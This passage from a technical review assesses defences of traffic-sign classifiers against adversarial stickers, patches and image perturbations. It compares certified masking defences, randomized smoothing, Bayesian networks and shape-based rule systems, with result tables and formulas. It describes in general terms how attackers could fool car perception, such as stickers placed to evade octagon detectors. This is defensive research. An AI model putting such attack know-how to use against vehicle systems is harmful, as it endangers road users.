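The condition often holds on everyday photographs. Using a vision-transformer network, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended network's. On small pictures of single digits from house numbers, an ordinarily trained ResNet (a widely used type of image network) classified 96.6% correctly without an attack, but its certified accuracy was 0.9%, which suggested that traffic signs might also be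 difficult.

Saxena and colleagues found nearly the same result with traffic signs. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains cropped pictures of 43 kinds of sign. They tested a small network on 32-pixel pictures and a much larger one, ResNet-50, on 128-pixel pictures with 20-pixel patches and 38-pixel masks. The patch covered 2.4% of the picture in both cases.

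| Network | Training | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | Mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

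German speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 differ only in a digit near the centre, so a mask can hide what distinguishes them, whereas a dog with a square missing is still recognisable. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the normally trained small network misclassified about 3% of pictures with a single mask near the border, but 50 to 59% under each of the four central masks. One wrong answer among the 666 checks loses the certificate, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures in the test. The defence also hides much more of the sign than the attacker does, since a 38-pixel mask has 3.6 times the area of a 20-pixel patch. Smaller masks would help, but covering every position would take more of them. If the masks on the 32-pixel pictures were no larger than the patch, the defence would need 784 of them, and the certificate would require over 300,000 checks per picture.

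Mask-aware training leaves the defence alone and changes the network. During training, every picture has a random pair of the defence's own masks on it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\pi}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x \odot m_i \odot m_j),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\ell$ is its error. Under the distribution $\pi$, one mask comes from the whole grid, and the other comes from the central 4 by 4 block half the time and from the whole grid otherwise. Training minimises the average error over pairs of masks, but the certificate still requires the right answer for every pair, so the proof remains valid for the new network. ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%.

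The gain is large, but the baseline was weak, because Saxena and colleagues compared mask-aware training only with training that used no masks at all. Xiang and colleagues had already trained their networks with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training pictures, and on the house numbers this alone raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saha and colleagues improved on Cutout for ordinary photographs in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). It is therefore unknown how much Saxena and colleagues' choice of masks and emphasis on the centre add to plain Cutout.

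It is also unclear how a network distinguishes 50 from 80 when masks cover the middle of the sign. Saxena and colleagues write that their method forces it to rely on cues away from the centre. These could be the uncovered edges of the digits, or background features that happen to correlate with certain speed limits in the data. The background features would be much less useful on a new road. A separate certified accuracy for speed limits after mask-aware training would help settle this, but the study does not include one.

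### How far to trust the sign results

The certified figure of 60.0% comes from a random sample of 2,000 of the benchmark's 12,630 test pictures, so it has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. Variation between training runs is a bigger unknown, because the researchers trained each network once.

The attacked accuracy of 85.7% is less reliable. For each picture, the attack optimised a digital patch at one random position for 100 steps, and it targeted the undefended network. An adaptive attacker would choose the position and also target the masking rules. The attack was also fairly weak, as the normally trained ResNet-50 still classified 76.6% of the attacked pictures correctly without a defence. In the ImageNet test by Xiang and colleagues, 100 steps at one position reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 1.7%. The worst possible patches would leave the defended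 sign classifier with an unknown accuracy between 60.0% and 85.7%.

The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The normally trained, undefended ResNet-50 classifies 99.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.7% with mask-aware training and the defence. The error rate is therefore nearly eight times as high, at 6.3% instead of 0.8%. Of the 5.5 percentage points lost, 1.3 come from the training and 4.2 from the masking rules.

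Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the attack prior, which the worst-case designer hoped to do without. Let $\alpha$ be the share of signs that carry a patch like the ones in the study. The defended network makes fewer errors overall only if

$$(85.7 - 76.6)\,\alpha > (99.2 - 93.7)\,(1 - \alpha)$$

that is, if people have tampered with more than about 38% of signs. Suppose that a better attack fooled the undefended network every time and the defended one still scored 85.7%. Even then the break-even point would be 6%. These sums treat all errors alike, and attackers choose the dangerous ones. If an error on an attacked sign costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the study's own figures put the break-even point at about 0.6%. A certificate is valid whatever the attack prior is, but the decision to install the defence is not independent of it.

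### The computing bill

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser averaged 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card, against 17 for the undefended network. A car at 45 mph covers about 13.5 metres in 672 milliseconds. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but it also cut the certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%, because each mask has to be larger when there are fewer of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel on several graphics cards. They also describe a variant in which conflicting masks compete in pairs. Even in the worst case, its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while the standard version's grows with the square of that number. The variant has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy without an attack.

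*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masks. It arranges the masks so that at least $k$ of them hide any possible patch, classifies the image once under each mask, and counts the labels. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree and one label has exactly $k$ votes, it returns that label, on the reasoning that those votes come from the masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The experiments include no traffic signs.

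CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, but the paper's formula gives $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ masks for a 224-pixel picture with 32-pixel patches, 48-pixel masks and sixfold coverage. PatchCleanser with its usual 36 masks needs 36 classifications when they all agree and at most 666 when they don't. Lyu and colleagues report no measured run times, so their claim of a faster defence rests only on how computation grows with the number of masks.

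The guarantee also looks incomplete. The paper proves that enough masks hide every patch, but not that the vote then gives the correct label. Suppose exactly six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, a seventh hides most of it and also gives the correct label, and all the others give the attacker's label. No label has exactly six votes, so the defence returns the majority label, which is wrong. An adaptive attacker could try to design a patch with this effect. Until somebody proves a condition that rules out such cases, it is safer not to treat the 75.5% as certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Hiding one region at a time is enough for a weaker guarantee, that the system will detect a patch. Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% for Minority Reports, a defence of that kind, but an attacker can force it to withhold an answer every time.

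### When the picture already has a patch on it

A car would benefit from a certificate for the picture in front of it, which may already contain a patch. It could run the 666 checks on that picture and trust the label if they all agree with the network's unmasked output. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method gives no certificate when a patch has fooled the network on a picture that would have passed the checks when clean. A mask over the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the unmasked output. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label in this case, but the car cannot distinguish it from a case in which the label may be wrong.

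Their remedy uses up to four masks at once. When the checks disagree, the system looks for a mask that keeps the label the same no matter which two masks are added to it, which suggests that there is only one patch. If the label also stays the same with any three added masks, the system issues a certificate. The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches. Among the pictures where the patch had fooled the network, their method returned a correct, certified label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, the method's share fell to 24.8%. At that size, it labelled 49.0% of all patched pictures correctly, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE.

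The test pictures included no traffic signs, which would be harder. Four 9-by-9-pixel masks can hide nearly a third of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and two already cause trouble with speed-limit signs. The certificate also guarantees only that a patch has not changed the label, so the car can receive a certificate for a wrong answer if the network would have misread the clean sign.

### Street scenes and video

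All the results so far concern classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, but a car needs a detector.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) describes itself as the first provable defence of detectors against hiding attacks. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) report in *ObjectSeeker* that it certified only about 30% of objects on one standard set of photographs and 10% on another, even when the patch covered only 1% of the picture and had to stay far from the object. Their defence draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defence doesn't need to know the patch's shape or size. It then adds boxes found only on the masked pictures to those found on the full picture,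 and removes duplicates. The researchers report that it certifies two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, on sets that include road scenes, and that using it lowers performance without an attack by about 1%.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee is looser than a classifier's. It promises a box $b'$ with the right label that covers more than a chosen fraction $T$ of the object's true box $b$:

$$\frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b|} > T$$

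The promise also covers only hiding attacks, because adding boxes is no help against an appearing attack.

For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest applying PatchCleanser to some of the frames, and Lyu and colleagues name video as a future extension of CertMask. A simple majority vote across frames would extend the single-frame guarantee to a car's whole approach to a sign. If six of ten frames have certificates, no patch within the threat model can make a wrong label win the vote. A certified accuracy of 60% does not make this likely for every sign, because frames of the same sign resemble one another. A warning sign with a bold symbol may be certified in nearly all frames and a speed-limit sign in hardly any.

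### Randomized smoothing

Other certificates concern small changes to the whole picture instead of large changes in one place. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Yan and Yin count among the two most promising defences, along with adversarial training. The defender adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the most common label:

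$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to the picture can only slightly alter the mix of noisy copies, so a label with a clear lead keeps it. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the leading label, $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The label then stays the same for every change whose size is below

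$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. No larger radius is provable from these two probabilities alone.

PatchCleanser's certificate is absolute, but this one holds only with a stated statistical confidence, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Suppose the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "stop". The defender can then state with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. The remaining 0.1% is the risk of an unlucky draw of noise. The 99.9% doesn't measure the probability of an attack or the probability that the sign is a stop sign, so it is not the kind of posterior a belief-based policy uses.

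A radius of 1.23 is small compared with the change a sticker makes. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white is a change of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which already exceeds the radius, and doing the same to a 5×5-pixel patch is a change of about 8.7. If the change is spread evenly over a 32×32-pixel colour image, the radius allows each value to move by about 2% of its range.

A method related to smoothing does handle patches. It classifies many small regions of the picture separately and takes a majority vote. A patch touches only some of the regions, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. The method uses no random noise, so its certificate is as definite as PatchCleanser's, but each vote is based on very little of the picture. Zhou and colleagues found that a recent defence of this type classified 71.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, about ten points below the masking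 defences.

### Attacks outside the certificate

Saxena and colleagues' certificates apply to a single patch that fits inside one mask. On a sign 60 cm across that fills the picture, 5 pixels out of 32 correspond to a sticker about 9 cm wide. A defender can plan for bigger stickers by using bigger masks, but certified accuracy drops. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for patches covering 8% of the picture and to 20.5% for patches covering a quarter of it.

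Several stickers are harder to defend against than one of the same total area. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of ImageNet pictures against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any pictures against two patches of about 4.6% each. Spreading stickers over a sign is a realistic attack, as Eykholt and colleagues showed by sticking black and white shapes on a stop sign.

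Light from a projector can change every pixel of the sign, so no mask can cover the attack and PatchCleanser's proof does not apply. Smoothing's proof covers changes to every pixel, but only small ones. If the light brightens each value in a 32-by-32-pixel image by a tenth of its range, the total change is about 5.5, more than four times the radius in the example above.

The certificates also do not protect against a wholly false sign. If somebody puts up a well-made stop sign on an open road, the correct label for the picture is "stop", and a certified classifier reliably returns it. Only other evidence, such as a map, can show that the sign does not belong there. The sign certificates apply to a picture that has already been cropped, so they do not cover a patch that makes the detector miss the sign or crop it badly. Certified control is a separate line of work that checks the car's planned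 action instead of the label.

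## Laboratory tests of defences that reason with probabilities

Defences that reason with probabilities give the car a belief about the sign, whereas PatchCleanser and the other masking defences give it only a label backed by a proof. Few of the probabilistic defences come with a proof, so most of the evidence for them is their accuracy under attack. The simplest idea in this field was that a network that properly measured its own uncertainty would resist attacks without any further defence.

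### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has a single value for each of its parameters. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over them, because many combinations of values fit the training pictures about equally well. To classify a picture $x$, the software draws $S$ complete networks from this distribution and averages their answers:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

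Here $\theta_s$ stands for the parameters of draw $s$ and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The uncertainty of the averaged answer splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels have equal probability. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, and it measures uncertainty about the road. The second measures uncertainty about the model, and it is large when the networks are confident but disagree. The formula has no term for an attacker.

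Researchers still had two reasons to hope for robustness. Carbone and co-authors argued in 2020 that, as training data grows without limit, the gradients that guide an attack cancel out when averaged over the sampled networks. Others reasoned that a tampered picture looks unlike anything in the training data, so the sampled networks should disagree about it and the software could refuse to answer. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that a growing number of papers assumed this "inherent" robustness, and tested it.

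The tests used Bayesian networks trained in four ways. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that get closer to the exact distribution the longer it runs, but it is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters. The other three methods are approximations that need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network. Two kinds of variational inference fit a simpler distribution, one to the parameters and the other to the functions the network computes.

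The attacker knew the whole model and could sample networks from its distribution. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range on handwritten digits, 0.1 on small pictures of clothing, and 8 levels out of 255 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack took 40 steps, each of which increased the error in the average answer from ten sampled networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The tests on digits and clothing used a small network, and those on photographs used a larger one that was too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

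| Training method | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attacked | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| Variational, parameters | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 94.8 | 5.3 |
| Variational, functions | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 93.5 | 5.2 |
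| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 | 93.5 | 4.7 |

Random guessing would get 10% right. The Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one, and on digits and clothing they did very slightly worse. This is probably because all the sampled networks have the same design and training data, so they share most of their weaknesses. An attack on their average then finds pictures to which they give the same wrong label.

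### Using uncertainty as an alarm

A Bayesian network could still be useful if its uncertainty rose on attacked pictures. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, had the software reject the most uncertain ones first, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining pictures over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. They calculate that the score would be 87.5 if the software rejected all the attacked pictures first, 50 if it rejected pictures at random, and 12.5 if it rejected all the clean pictures first.

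The alarm worked well against a one-step attack, scoring 75 to 89 on digits, which may be why early papers that tested only weak attacks reported such encouraging results. The researchers also tried a stronger attack, with 40 steps aimed at making the label wrong and another 40 at lowering the uncertainty, all within the permitted range of changes. Against this attack, the three approximate methods scored 17 to 29 on all three sets of pictures, so the software mostly kept the attacked pictures and discarded the clean ones. The attacker hardly needs to know about the alarm, since attacking the label alone already lowered the dropout network's score to 25 on digits.

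Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60 on digits and 41 on clothing. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but a score of 60 is above random rejection. This suggests that some of the failure comes from poor approximation of the distribution rather than from the Bayesian idea itself. This is hard to check on a network large enough for street scenes, because their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 parameters.

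They also showed digit networks pictures of clothing, which the networks should reject. Scores were about 84 without an attack. Small changes to the clothing pictures reduced them to between 15 and 20 for the approximate methods and to 47 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because the networks became more certain about the clothing than about real digits. The equivalent on a road would be software that accepts a doctored advertisement as a traffic sign and rejects the real sign beside it.

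### How earlier papers got it wrong

Feng and colleagues also checked the published code of four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks. In all four, the attack program applied the softmax formula twice. Standard attack software expects raw scores and uses softmax to convert them into probabilities, but a Bayesian network already outputs probabilities. With two labels, the second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. The error then barely changes as the picture changes, so the attack gets little information about which changes would increase it.

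Carbone and co-authors, and Bortolussi and co-authors in a 2022 follow-up, also averaged the gradients of separate networks when they should have taken the gradient of the averaged answer. Their networks produced such large raw scores that the computer rounded many gradients to zero, so the attack left those images unchanged. Correcting these problems reduced accuracy on attacked digits from the reported 97% to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for the variational network. Feng and colleagues dispute that these experiments support the theory about unlimited data, but not the theory itself.

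Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that uncertainty could reveal attacks on pictures of cats and dogs. They compared these with pictures containing random noise, but their code capped pixel values at 1 instead of 255. This erased most of each noisy picture and made them all look alike, so the network was very sure about them, and the clean and attacked pictures looked suspicious only by comparison. With the errors fixed, rejection by uncertainty did no better than chance. Jiaru Zhang and co-authors (2021) attacked one randomly chosen network at a time instead of the average. When the multi-step attack targeted the average, their already modest result of 11.4% dropped to 4.2%.

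These mistakes all weakened the attack and made the defence look better, and none of them would be visible in a table of results. Among other checks, Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted change to see whether the model eventually fails. If a network still classifies pictures correctly after changes that should make them unrecognisable, the attack is probably faulty.

Their experiments included no road signs, and all of their attackers had full access to the model, so an attacker without it might do worse. Later work on Bayesian models supports the same conclusion, however. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, cite their own earlier attacks on the full predicted distribution and a method by Carreau and co-authors that corrupts a Bayesian model by deleting and duplicating training data. They conclude that a Bayesian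 model gives an attacker more targets, since he can distort the stated uncertainty as well as the answer.

### Treating the attack as a random process

If modelling uncertainty about the network is not enough, a defence can also model uncertainty about the attacker. Arce and colleagues use a stochastic channel, a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the pictures $x'$ that the camera may deliver when the untouched picture is $x$. The distribution can depend on the network's parameters $\theta$ because the attacker may know them. A channel for stop signs might leave the picture unchanged with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the attack prior, and otherwise add a sticker of random size in a random place.

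The framework offers a defence at test time and a defence in training. At test time the software asks which untouched pictures could have led to the one it received. This is the idea from Gallego and colleagues of averaging over possible originals, with uncertainty about the network added. In the simplest version, the training pictures stand in for all possible originals. Sampled network $s$ then gives the answer

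$$p_s(y \mid x') = \sum_i w_{si}\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s), \qquad w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{k} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}$$

and the software averages these answers over all the sampled networks. A training picture gets a large weight if the channel could easily have turned it into $x'$. An "online" version also gives more weight to those sampled networks that make the received picture more probable. Both versions need the whole training set at hand while the car is driving. They also need a formula for $p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)$, and an attack that runs for dozens of steps has none.

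The training defence moves this work to the factory. It replaces the usual probability of a training label with an average over attacks:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\, p(x_i' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx_i'$$

In practice, the computer draws random attacks on each training picture and minimises the average error over them. Once trained, the network runs as fast as any other Bayesian network. However, this version makes the slightly odd assumption that the label depends on the altered picture. The test-time version assumes that the label was settled before the attack, as it is for a real stop sign. Arce and colleagues prove that the two versions lead to different predictions.

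Two well-known defences are special cases. If the channel always delivers the single most damaging attack and the distribution over parameters shrinks to one value, the training defence becomes adversarial training. If the channel only adds normally distributed noise, the test-time defence becomes randomized smoothing. Gallego and colleagues likewise interpret adversarial training as certainty about one attack. Training against a spread of attacks, however, risks neglecting a rare and very damaging one.

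### What the channel achieved on digits

Arce and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The attacker could change a picture by up to 2, measured as in randomized smoothing. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each pixel by about 7% of its range. The log loss in the table is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct digit, so lower is better.

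| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, one-step attack | Correct, 50-step attack | Log loss, no attack | Log loss, 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Attacks from a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Mixture of attack types | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
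| Test-time defence, online | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The comparison between 70% for the mixture and 14% for adversarial training is uneven because the two networks were trained on different attacks. The adversarially trained network was trained only on one-step attacks, and it classified just 44% correctly even against those. The mixture network was trained on several types of attack, including multi-step ones of the kind used in the test. Adversarial training can do much better on digits. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% with multi-step training, although their test set a different limit on what an attack could change, so the figures are not directly comparable.

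A fairer comparison is with the network trained on one-step attacks plus random noise, which scored 67%. Its training used the same type of attack as the adversarially trained network's, and the same half-and-half mix of clean and attacked pictures. The network trained on attacks generated by a second network scored 60%, with no fixed attack method in its training. Randomness in the training attacks therefore seems to help a good deal, but the experiment does not show whether it helps more than the usual remedy of training on stronger attacks.

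Training on half clean and half attacked pictures works like setting the attack prior to 50%. A network trained only on attacked pictures with noise scored 84% on clean digits, while the mixed network matched the undefended one. The test-time defence had the best accuracy under the 50-step attack. Compared with the mixed network, it was 11 points more accurate on attacked pictures but 8 points less accurate on clean ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 42% of the pictures are attacked.

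For a belief-based policy, the probabilities matter more than accuracy, because the car acts on them. A system that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have a log loss of 2.30, and under the 50-step attack every defence in the table did worse than that. The mixture's log loss of 2.88 comes almost entirely from the 30% of pictures it got wrong, so it typically gave the correct digit in those pictures a probability far below 0.001. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car brakes if the probability of a stop sign exceeds 0.01. With errors this confident, it would usually drive on. The defended network is therefore wrong less often, but hardly less confident when it is wrong. The test-time defence had a log loss of 3.46 even on clean digits, so its probabilities would be a poor basis for any decision.

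Arce and colleagues also tested the mixture on two small prediction tasks, wine quality and the energy use of buildings, and it again held up far better than their version of adversarial training. None of the experiments used pictures of roads or signs. The researchers list moving from robust predictions to robust decisions as future work.

### Shape as a second opinion

Stop signs, unlike digits, have an outline that no other sign shares. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds simple detectors for border and content to an ordinary sign classifier and combines their outputs using probabilities. *Adversarial training* and stochastic channels instead try to make one network more reliable. The paper's system, KEMLP, has 19 component models and covers 12 types of German sign.

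The detectors feed into two kinds of rule. A permissive rule infers the label from a detected feature, as in "if the border is an octagon, this is a stop sign". A preventative rule states a feature that the label requires, as in "if this is a stop sign, the border must be an octagon". Each type of sign has one rule of each kind. For signs that share a border, such as speed limits, the permissive rule relies on the content, for example the digits 50.

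A factor graph joins the outputs. This is a diagram of variables in which each rule has a weight and adds that weight to the score of every label that satisfies it. Write $s_*$ for the main network's verdict on "stop sign" (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the octagon detectors in the permissive and the preventative rule. The log-odds of a stop sign are then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{not stop})} = b + w_*(2s_* - 1) + w_1 s_1 - w_2(1 - s_2)$$

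where $b$ reflects how common stop signs are. Take invented weights of 2 for the main network and 3 for each rule, with $b = 0$. If stickers make the main network miss the sign while both detectors still report an octagon, the log-odds are $-2 + 3 = 1$ and the probability of a stop sign is 73%. If the attack also fools both detectors, the log-odds are $-2 - 3 = -5$ and the probability falls below 1%.

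GrabCut, an older image-cutting algorithm that doesn't use a neural network, separates the sign from its background. The software then keeps only the border, which a small neural network classifies. The detectors resist stickers because keeping only the border removes any in the middle of the sign before the network processes the picture. The content detectors similarly work from the edges of the symbols or digits.

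The weights are learned from training data, which is adjusted to reflect the attack prior. The main network is right on more than 99% of clean pictures, so training on clean pictures alone would give it nearly all the influence. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped its output at random in a chosen share of the training examples. In a simplified yes-or-no version with independent errors, the best weight for a model with error rate $e$ is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. The main network's weight is then about 5.1 on clean data and about 0.4 if 40% of its outputs are flipped. A higher attack prior therefore makes the system rely more on shape and content.

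### Forty stop signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues digitally added the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had designed to the same 40 pictures of stop signs. They combined KEMLP with several main networks, including some with adversarial training and some with occlusion training. In occlusion training, the network is trained on pictures in which a small rectangle is filled with the most damaging pixels a search can find. The table gives the percentage of stop signs that each version classified correctly.

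| Main network | Alone, clean | Alone, with stickers | In KEMLP, clean | In KEMLP, with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 4 levels | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 16 levels | 87.5 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Occlusion training, 5-pixel square | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion training, 7-pixel square | 57.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |

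KEMLP raised the ordinary network from 2 correct pictures to 35 out of 40. That is a large effect even in a small test, but small differences mean little when each picture counts for 2.5 percentage points. If the pictures count as independent, the 87.5% is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%. The network with 5-pixel occlusion training got 36 pictures right without KEMLP. A worst-case method aimed at the right kind of attack therefore did as well as KEMLP's rules, though it made two errors on clean signs. Combining KEMLP with the occlusion-trained network got every picture right.

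The stop sign is also the easiest case for a defence based on shape. The stickers cover part of the face but leave the sign's outline intact, and Eykholt and colleagues designed them to fool a classifier, not a shape detector. An adaptive attacker would target the edge, for instance with stickers that match the background colour, so that GrabCut cuts out something other than an octagon. Gürel and colleagues did not try this. Their white-box attacks targeted only the main network, partly because GrabCut has no gradient to follow. A missing gradient also made the faulty Bayesian experiments look good, so it is little evidence that the system would be hard to fool by other means.

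One experiment did attack KEMLP as a whole, using changes spread over the entire picture. The researchers trained a network to imitate KEMLP's answers, designed attacks on the imitation, and applied them to KEMLP. The test used 3,888 pictures covering all 12 types of sign. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, KEMLP was 76.2% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary network. The gain was larger when the attack targeted the main network directly, from 43.1% to 71.8%.

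The benefit shrinks further if the main network is already robust. With adversarial training for changes of up to 16 levels, KEMLP raised accuracy under the imitation attack of that size only from 77.1% to 78.1%. With changes of up to 32 levels, KEMLP lowered it slightly, from 70.1% to 68.4%. An attack on an imitation is also weaker than an attack on the real system, so these figures probably overstate how well KEMLP works. They are still the best available indication of how much benefit remains when the attacker takes the detectors into account.

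On clean pictures, KEMLP was 98.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary network, so its error rate was nearly three times as high. The size of this gap depends on the attack prior. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and reported the best results for each kind of test, using 0.4 for the stickers, 0.8 for direct attacks on the main network, and 0.2 for imitation attacks and ordinary disturbances such as fog. A carmaker would have to choose one value before knowing what the attackers will do. With the value fixed at 0.5, KEMLP still improved on the ordinary network across a wide range of attacks, so the choice of prior does not explain the whole gain.

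### Detectors that fail together

Gürel and colleagues back their experiments with a theorem. They assume that the models err independently of one another once the true label is known and it is known whether the picture is clean or attacked. Suppose that there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventative detectors, that each gives the right signal with probability $\alpha_d$ and a false one with probability $\epsilon_d$, and that the main network is always right on clean pictures and always wrong on attacked ones. Then the accuracy, weighted over clean and attacked pictures, satisfies

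$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-2n(\alpha_d - \epsilon_d)^2}$$

With $\alpha_d = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_d = 0.1$, this guarantees 72% for one detector of each kind and 99.8% for five, so adding mediocre detectors would soon make the system almost perfect.

The assumption allows for one shared cause of error, the attack, which is better than treating ten frames of a stickered sign as independent. But the two octagon detectors in KEMLP both rely on the border that GrabCut extracts. If snow covers the rim, or GrabCut mistakes a red wall for part of the sign, both detectors fail together. They then provide closer to one piece of evidence about shape than two, but the log-odds formula counts both. Adding more detectors of this type would raise the system's confidence more than the extra information justifies.

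Even with independent errors, the theory doesn't cover the sticker experiment. A second theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP must beat its main network. With the ordinary network's average of 52.5% over clean and stickered signs, even flawless detectors would meet that condition only if there were at least five of each kind. A stop sign has one of each. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the experimental improvement from 2 pictures to 35 is consistent with the theorem but not guaranteed by it.

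### Proving limits on a belief

A proof could make up for this if it applied to the probability that the car acts on. Suppose that no attack in the threat model can push the main network's probability of a stop sign below 0.05, or the octagon detector's probability below 0.90. Suppose also that the software starts from even odds and multiplies the odds from the two models. The posterior odds are then at least

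$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 0.47$$

which is a probability of about 32%. With the earlier losses the car brakes above 1%, so it brakes under every attack in the threat model. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a belief-based policy can carry a worst-case guarantee. It also holds when the attack pushes both models to their limits at once, so nobody has to assume independent errors to prove that the car will brake.

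Proofs of this kind are hard to get for Bayesian neural networks because they have to cover a whole distribution of networks. Wicker and co-authors (2021) changed the training objective so that the distribution favours networks with provable resistance to small changes. Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the true posterior, so it is doubtful that it still counts as a belief in the Bayesian sense. They also found the double softmax and the gradient error in the paper's attack code. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had scored 40% on attacked pictures of clothing with that code, and they put the correct figure at around 6%. Those errors affect the accuracy under attack and not the proofs, but proofs in this area cover much smaller changes than the attacks do.

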